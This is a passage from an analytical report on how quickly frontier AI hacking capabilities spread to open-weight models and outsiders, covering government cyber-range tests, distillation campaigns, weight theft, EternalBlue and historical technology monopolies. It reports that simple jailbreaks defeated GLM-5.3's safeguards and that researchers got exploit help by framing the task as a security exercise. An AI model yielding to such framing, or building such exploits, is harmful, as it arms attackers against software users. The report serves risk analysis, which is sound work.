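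Later in July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits. The testers used ExploitBench, a public test that is based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

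Two months later, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the same set of flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic ran that test under its own conditions, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the best open-weight result went very quickly from no complete exploits to nearly as many as Mythos Preview.

Other estimates from 2026 fall in the same range. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as high on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks to measure how long a task, in human working time, each model could complete. Open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months.

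In the most recent test, UK AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better defences (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). One of them, Doing Life, has real-time antivirus software on every machine and doesn't accept weaker login methods (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro took over this network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Each success with Kimi cost about $42.

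Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, because a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while the hacking skill available to anyone who downloads a model had risen.

| Measured by | What it measured | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general capability, average since 2023 | October 2025 | 3.5 |
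| Epoch AI | general capability, average for early 2026 | May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Raschka | general capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release of weights | December 2026 | 2 |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | 32-step network | July 2026 | just under 7 |
| Barry | hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| UK AISI | three better-defended networks | December 2026 | about 5, from the June model to the November weights |

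### Why the figures differ

An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. For each benchmark, the researchers chose a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score. The most likely explanation for the larger gap on private benchmarks is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for the public ones.

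The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a fault in the host's set-up can lower a model's scores. CAISI, the American testing centre, avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and still found a large gap on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

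On a public test of graduate-level science, the same three models scored 91%, 96% and 93%. The scores are close partly because the test has become too easy to show differences between the models. Training for public tests probably contributes too. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of software engineering.

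One public test suggests that closed models have no lead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, which could presumably test only the public versions of its competitors' models, whose safeguards may block some hacking tasks. The British and American government testers switch those safeguards off.

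Which kind of test is better for a safety argument depends on the attack. Training on public examples gives little help against an unfamiliar system, so the lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests may be the better guide there. But someone attacking a popular browser can practise on years of published flaws, much as a developer can practise on a public benchmark.

Lags also tend to be longer on longer tasks, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps, such as when a model chains several flaws together. Over 32 steps, a model that is 98% reliable at each step completes about half its attempts, while one that is 95% reliable completes about a fifth. The computing power that testers allow also matters. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the units of text that models process), and tasks of 10.5 hours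 with ten million. An attacker using a cheap open-weight model may be able to afford more tokens than the testers allowed.

The lag also depends on whether testers look at average or best performance. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. Judged by best performance, open-weight models were only about three months behind, even though Kimi K3's average run ended more than 11 steps before those of the best American models. The three-month lag is more relevant for attackers who need only one success and can tolerate nine failures.

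The estimated lag also depends heavily on which closed model the testers choose for comparison. UK AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, about five months before Kimi's weights. But Epoch AI noted when Mythos 5 came out that it was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new networks, closed models had already reached this level in April, and the lag was about seven months.

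Versions of a model with the same name can differ in skill. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the May version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while the original April version completed it in 3. The May version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. An open-weight model could match the April version and still be well behind the May version.

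### What the public gap misses

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because the leading laboratories don't always release their strongest models. Its index includes only models with enough public test results, and at least one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, appears in its data without a score.

Mythos gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. If Anthropic held it back for the four months before the April announcement, the company had it by about December 2025. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was building exploits nearly as well by September 2026, about nine months after Anthropic had Mythos but only five months after the public heard of it. The extra four months help a developer that uses them to find and fix weaknesses, but they are much less useful if nobody outside the company can prepare.

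Developers of open-weight models also have models that the public doesn't. In August, Z.ai was still giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios. Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026), so it may have had a version that was better at hacking than the one UK AISI tested. A government that could put pressure on Moonshot might be able to get that version.

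Rival laboratories in the United States are even closer. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the two models could easily be equally good. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

General capability shows a similar pattern. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 had come out in early September, so Google matched it in less than two months. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That put Anthropic 8 points ahead of Argon, the same as the gap between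 closed and open-weight models in May. A safety argument that counts rival developers as possible attackers shouldn't assume a lead of more than a few weeks.

The gap is hardest to estimate for states, because hostile ones don't publish their test results. Some friendly governments are barely behind. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they compared it with versions of leading American models that had developer-level safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers can't get. A hostile state would have to steal a leading model, get past its safeguards or build its own, but it might also have expert hackers and secret tools that make up for a weaker model. A developer defending against such a state has no public evidence that it has any lead.

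### When could an open-weight model beat the hardest network?

UK AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, can be used to date these lags. The network has no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models took over the network without help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 didn't complete it either, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

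The dates below are an extrapolation, and the institute hasn't made such a forecast. They assume open-weight models keep trailing by one of the lags already measured. The extrapolation starts from September 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

| Assumed lag | Where the figure comes from | An open-weight model beats Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | first completions of The Last Ones | December 2026 |
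| 4 months | short hacking tasks | January 2027 |
| 7 months | 32-step network and Epoch AI's hacking index | April 2027 |
| 10 months | longest lags in 2025 and on private benchmarks | July 2027 |

The range from January to April seems most plausible, but it could be wrong in either direction. In July, AISI cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on schedule, which makes the next jump more likely to spread at a similar speed. But this is only one case, and the jump to GPT-6 Astra may be harder to copy. Moonshot and other developers could also weaken their models' hacking skills further before publishing them.

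The December dates depend on a single success, whereas GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. An open-weight model that beats Zero Energy once in ten attempts could arrive months before one that does so reliably. Cost is unlikely to stop attackers for long, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and ten runs at that price would cost $1,680.

Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-defended company. Nobody was defending the network during the tests, and a set-up error gave the OpenAI models more access at the start than the institute intended. An open-weight model might therefore beat Zero Energy in early 2027 and still fail against a company whose security staff notice the attack and respond.

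## How do AI capabilities and attack tools reach outsiders, and how quickly?

AI capabilities usually take months to reach outsiders because somebody has to train another model, while a finished attack tool can reach them in days because they only have to copy it. A developer's available lead depends on the fastest of several routes that its likely attackers can use.

### Published ideas and staff who change employer

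Much of what a follower needs is already public. For example, every large language model relies on attention, which Google researchers described in a public 2017 paper. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho points out that OpenAI and Google, which have enormous computing resources, developed many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models. Ho doubts that labs with less computing power will find new ideas faster, so they have good reason to copy.

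Papers leave out many details, such as which experiments failed and which settings kept a large training run stable. Staff who change employers take this knowledge with them even if they take no documents. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in March 2023 it released its first Claude model on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

Fewer researchers move from the United States to China. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power, and guesses that this is part of why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) still lists returning staff, along with espionage and smuggled chips, among the American sources of Chinese capability. But job moves probably help rival American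 laboratories, which trail the frontier by weeks, more than they help Chinese ones.

### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the cost of training a model to a given standard falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that more people can afford to train such a model. The performance effect is that those who could already afford it can train a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

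The performance effect is reassuring for a developer who wants to stay ahead of rivals, but the access effect usually matters more for a safety argument, because outsiders only need enough capability to make the deployed system fail.

The cost of training a model to a given performance falls quickly, but not quickly enough to explain how close followers are to the leading developers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. Together, these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.7 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $27 million in a year, and someone with $1 million would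 have to wait about three and a half years to train it.

Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months, using about one eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training computation. At Ho's rate, six months of better algorithms would reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 1.7, leaving a factor of more than six unexplained. Algorithms may have improved faster recently, and outsiders can only estimate what GPT-5 used, but something besides better algorithms probably helped too.

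One explanation for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI labs is that Chinese engineers got better at saving computation because they had less of it. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, said that Chinese engineers had found algorithms that make attention about ten times less complex to calculate (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). American developers and officials mostly blame copying for the narrowing gap.

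Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card also match frontier performance within a year or less. The hardware needed to run Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, at home costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, according to jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who do it without permission.

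Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model for its own training by having it grade answers against set criteria.

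Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Distillation can start almost as soon as a model comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Most of the delay on this route must therefore come from training and testing the follower's model.

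OpenAI and US agencies made similar accusations. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take its models' abilities, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the committee. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but didn't say the government had directed it. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

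On September 30, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. This reasoning is valuable training data because it shows how a model reaches its answers. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports that the campaign involved 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot.

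### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

Anthropic says that Chinese AI companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it competes with these companies and supports the export controls that their progress seems to undermine. The claim could still be right, but counts of accounts and exchanges show only that the companies tried distillation, not how much it helped.

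Several observers think distillation helped only modestly. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's outputs are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but doubts that Chinese laboratories would slow down much without them. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* concludes that distillation accounts for at most a relatively small part of that model's ability, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training tasks. thezvi takes a middle position in *On Kimi K3*. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed but is "clearly nothing close to the whole story", since Kimi K3 performs about as well as one would expect from a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

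Distillation probably cannot replace ordinary training, because it yields too little data. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude contained 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, they would total 17 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an earlier model, on 15.5 trillion, about 900 times as many. But a small amount of good data can still make a big difference late in training, when the goal is to improve how the model uses the knowledge it already has.

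The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, though the evidence is ambiguous. This is somewhat plausible for hacking, because a model trained on the outputs of a closed model that refuses to carry out attacks has few examples to learn from. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's networks about three months later, so the limitation was short-lived, whatever its cause.

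Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is better evidence that a follower can come close to the leader without distilling its best model. It nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, even though Z.ai had little opportunity to train on Mythos Preview's outputs because Anthropic restricted access to it. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments. However, the American agencies accuse Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, which may have given it a better model to start from.

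Distillation therefore probably shortens the lag but doesn't account for most of it. It would also be hard to block completely, because the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers (Lambert, *How distillation is used today*), and nobody can cut off access to them. Borrowing also goes in the other direction. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open-weight models.

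### Delayed and filtered open releases

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders get the model's full capabilities the same day. In 2026, two Chinese companies tried to limit this, one by delaying release and the other by removing training data.

Z.ai announced on August 14 that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

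The safeguards did little once the weights were released. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai's customers should have expected this, because in June hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the previous model, GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Two weeks is enough time for a browser that updates weekly to ship two more rounds of fixes, but it is of little use to an organisation that takes months to install them.

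Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
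| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Anyone who wanted the missing skill could also download DeepSeek's open model, which did better than the filtered Kimi, or train Kimi further on hacking data. Filtering by one company delays outsiders very little if its competitors don't filter too.

### Stolen weights

Most known leaks of model weights involve models that the developer had already shared. Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers on February 24, 2023, and by March 3 somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Both cases involved trusted people, and neither required a sophisticated break-in.

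No theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to be on the public record, but thieves have come fairly close. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details about the design of its technology, though not from the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A state that stole a model would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

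Copying a model's weights doesn't take long. At four bits per parameter, a model of Kimi K3's size fills about 1.4 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over three hours. Gaining access to the weights takes longer, but RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights described 38 ways to do it. A thief also gets models that the developer hasn't released, which distillation cannot provide.

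Stolen weights lose their value as newer models surpass them, but stolen training methods may stay useful for longer because the thief can also use them to build later models.

### Knowing that something is possible

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It hid the model's reasoning from users and did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. *Kimi K3* describes this as a Chinese laboratory switching to reasoning models extremely quickly, ahead of many American companies. DeepSeek could learn from o1 that the approach was worth a large investment without knowing how the model worked.

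Announcing a new AI capability shows other developers what to aim for and saves them from spending years on ideas that might fail. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could build complete exploits by itself, every other developer learned that current methods could achieve this. Z.ai may have been planning to train GLM-5.3 for hacking anyway, so nobody can tell how much time the announcement saved it.

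### EternalBlue and the tools that leaked before it

Attack tools can spread much faster than the skill needed to invent them. EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, is the best-documented case. The NSA developed it and kept it secret, reportedly for more than five years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 13, 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announces that it has stolen NSA tools |
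| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft publishes a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue uses |
| April 14, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12, 2017 | WannaCry, a malicious program that uses EternalBlue, begins to spread |
| June 27, 2017 | NotPetya, another such program, begins to spread |

Investigators have never publicly established when the theft happened or who the Shadow Brokers are. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, which explains why the fix came a month before the publication.

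WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, including computers at about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The NSA had used EternalBlue for years, and the WannaCry attackers used it worldwide only 28 days after it was published. Computers with Microsoft's fix were safe from this tool, but many organisations still had not installed the fix 59 days after its release. The White House later put the damage from NotPetya, which American officials attributed to the Russian military, at more than $10 billion.

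Symantec, a security company, reported in *Buckeye* (2019) that a Chinese espionage group of that name had used versions of the NSA's tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Its targets were in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, Vietnam and the Philippines. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely recorded an NSA attack as it happened and rebuilt the tools from the recording.

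If that is right, the NSA lost part of its lead by using its tools. An attacker who uses a tool against a skilled target risks giving the target a copy, and the target may never disclose that it has one. A developer therefore can't use an attack's first public appearance to date its spread, since that date would have been 13 months too late for Buckeye.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

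Outsiders can also find an attack independently. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND, 2017) and *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) tried to measure how often this happens with software flaws, and got very different answers.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | about 200 that a private group had found and mostly kept secret | more than 4,300 serious flaws in public records for Firefox, Chrome, Android and OpenSSL |
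| What counted as rediscovery | somebody else disclosed the flaw publicly | a second person reported the same flaw |
| Share rediscovered within a year | 5.7% | 15% to 20% |

Most of the difference probably comes from the kinds of flaw each group finds. Many people search for flaws in popular browsers using similar tools, often for a reward, so they tend to find the same ones. A private group that wants its discoveries to stay secret looks in less obvious places, and may not keep flaws that other people are likely to find.

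RAND's figure is also too low in one respect, because Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. They would have missed another agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret, and so would Herr and colleagues, who used public records.

The gap between the estimates matters a lot when a developer has several flaws to hide. If it has ten, and finding one doesn't change the odds of finding another, outsiders have a 44% chance of finding at least one within a year at RAND's rate and an 80% to 89% chance at the higher rates. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If 10,000 of them stayed unfixed for a year, outsiders would find about 570 at RAND's rate and 1,500 to 2,000 at the higher ones.

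AI will probably raise rediscovery rates, because thousands of people running the same model are likely to find many of the same flaws, whereas human experts differ in their training and habits. For a widely used product, a developer should treat even the 20% figure as optimistically low.

### From published fix to working attack

Attackers can locate a flaw by studying its published fix. Users remain exposed until they receive the fix, a period security researchers call the patch gap. Attackers used to need scarce expertise to exploit this gap.

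*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports on an Epoch AI experiment from October 2026. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working attacks against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers, who had described the task as a security exercise.

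The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preparation and early tests. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, although Ament and colleagues don't think this shows that Chrome is safe from better models. The most recent attacks also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

Closed models could already build working exploits from security fixes. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview did so for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's experiment showed that a model anyone can download can now build exploits from Firefox fixes too.

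WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited, but an attacker with GLM-5.3 might need only a day or two to turn a fix into an attack. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is still too slow if an attacker starts work the day a fix becomes public. An AI developer faces a similar problem if it describes a weakness in its safeguards before it has repaired every copy in use.

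### What slows diffusion

Attackers have long been slowed by their need for tacit skill, the knowledge that people gain from practice and rarely write down. In Epoch AI's study, research cost $100,000, about 100 times as much as a single attack, so most of the expense was getting the first attack to work. The need for tacit skill shrinks as models learn to do more of the work, and it disappears for anyone who gets a finished tool.

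A hardware shortage slows the people who build models much more than the people who use them. According to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites, the United States has about 74% of the world's computing power, and this should make it harder for others to train a frontier model. Running a model of Kimi K3's size takes at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even at four bits per parameter, but an attacker can rent the chips or pay a hosting company by the token.

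Attackers also need the organisation to choose targets, deliver the attack, avoid detection and use what they get. WannaCry's operators were bad at this. They had one of the best tools ever stolen but collected only about $140,000 in the first few months, and a British researcher stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, similarly notes that a hacker using Epoch AI's Firefox attack still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

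Finally, many people who could attack a system have no reason to. There was little to gain from beating KataGo, which probably explains much of its three years without a serious defeat. Lambert wrote that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. At the end of October, after a wave of serious flaws came to light in popular software, he still largely held this view but said he was nervous about it. Motives can change much faster than skills or hardware, particularly once a system controls something worth stealing.

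## How long have past technological monopolies lasted?

Powerful countries have usually matched each other's most important inventions within a few months to a few years. Some monopolies lasted much longer, mostly because few rivals tried hard to copy the technology or because copying it required skills and factories they lacked.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used past bomb and space projects to ask whether one AI project could get far ahead of all others. He found a gap of a few months to a few years between the leading project and the next, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). The table below covers similar cases and adds stealth aircraft and two older secrets.

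| Technology | First holder | Second holder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 16, 1945 | Soviet Union, August 29, 1949 | 4 years and 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1, 1952 | Soviet Union, August 12, 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, August 21, 1957 | United States, November 28, 1958 | 15 months |
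| Satellite, first in orbit | Soviet Union, October 4, 1957 | United States, January 31, 1958 | 4 months |
| Stealth combat aircraft, first flight | United States, June 18, 1981 | Russia, January 29, 2010 | 28 years and 7 months |
| Cotton mill using Arkwright's spinning machine | Britain, 1771 | Germany, about 1784 | about 13 years |
| Porcelain | China, by about the 7th century | Korea, by about the 10th century; Germany, 1708 | about 300 years to Korea, 1,000 to Europe |

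Several of these gaps depend on what counts as having the technology. The hydrogen device that the United States exploded in 1952 weighed over 70 tonnes, so no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was small enough for a bomber, but it was about 25 times weaker and got most of its energy from ordinary fission. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of the more powerful American type in November 1955, so the gap is three years instead of nine months if only that type counts. For missiles, the definition can even change which country was first. The Soviet Union flew one first, but the United States had its Atlas missile in service by the autumn of 1959, a few months before the Soviet military formally accepted its own.

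The shortest gap, for satellites, doesn't show how fast anyone can copy a technology, because the United States and the Soviet Union were working in parallel. The United States had announced its satellite programme in 1955, two years before Sputnik. Close followers often start at about the same time as the leader.

Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, measures how long a technology gave its holder a practical advantage, which is slightly different from how long the holder had a monopoly. Brow credits Britain with an advantage of about nine months from early-warning radar in 1940. German radars were smaller, more accurate and longer in range, but the British had connected theirs to a central system for directing fighters and the Germans hadn't. Brow dates the end of the general American advantage in stealth to 2002, eight years before Russia flew a stealth fighter,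 because by then China and Russia were developing defences to keep American forces at a distance. Brow's measure is closer to what a safety argument needs, because an outsider doesn't have to be able to build a system to defeat it.

### Why the stealth monopoly lasted so long

Stealth is the obvious exception among the modern cases. One reason is that most aircraft designers in the early 1970s thought it wasn't worth pursuing. The distance *R* at which radar detects an aircraft depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section *σ*, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar:

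*R* ∝ *σ*^(1/4)

Halving the cross-section therefore shortens the detection distance by only about a sixth. To cut the distance to a tenth, designers had to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Lockheed found a way to make very large reductions, and the American government kept even the existence of the programme secret. Brow quotes Lockheed engineer Alan Brown as saying that secrecy also denies an adversary "the knowledge that a problem has been solved".

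In Moscow in 1962, the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published part of the necessary theory, a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves, and Lockheed's engineers used a translation. The Soviet Union had the theory first but no reason to build a stealth aircraft around it. By the time the 1991 Gulf War showed what such aircraft could do, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and Russia had little money for new fighters in the following decade. The 28 years therefore partly measure how long the main rival wasn't trying or couldn't afford to. AI developers can't expect a similar delay, because their rivals already know that large models work and are spending heavily on them.

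### What was secret about the atomic bomb?

The physics of the atomic bomb was mostly public before the war. Scientists published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939, and physicists in several countries soon understood that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. The Americans' secrets were practical, such as which methods of producing bomb material worked on an industrial scale, how to run large reactors, and how to detonate a ball of plutonium by squeezing it evenly with explosives.

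The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb would work. Within a week, the American government also published the Smyth Report, which described in general terms how the Manhattan Project had produced its uranium and plutonium. In September 1945, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, said the weapon had required no new fundamental principles. They thought other countries could probably build one within a few years.

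Spies supplied many of the details that the report left out. By January 1945 the Soviet Union had at least two spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had let it skip many laborious stages. The historian David Holloway thinks the stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). A popular history, MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, says historians credit espionage with saving one to two years. If so, the monopoly would have lasted five to six years without espionage, which shortened it by a fifth to a third.

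The spies couldn't save more time because a bomb design is not much use without plutonium. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and learn to extract plutonium from their fuel. Its first experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one, and its first production reactor only in 1948. Kurchatov also couldn't tell most of his scientists where his information came from, and they had to check it in case it was wrong or planted. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb, although Soviet designers already had ideas for a better one, which they tested in 1951.

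### How long did people expect the monopoly to last?

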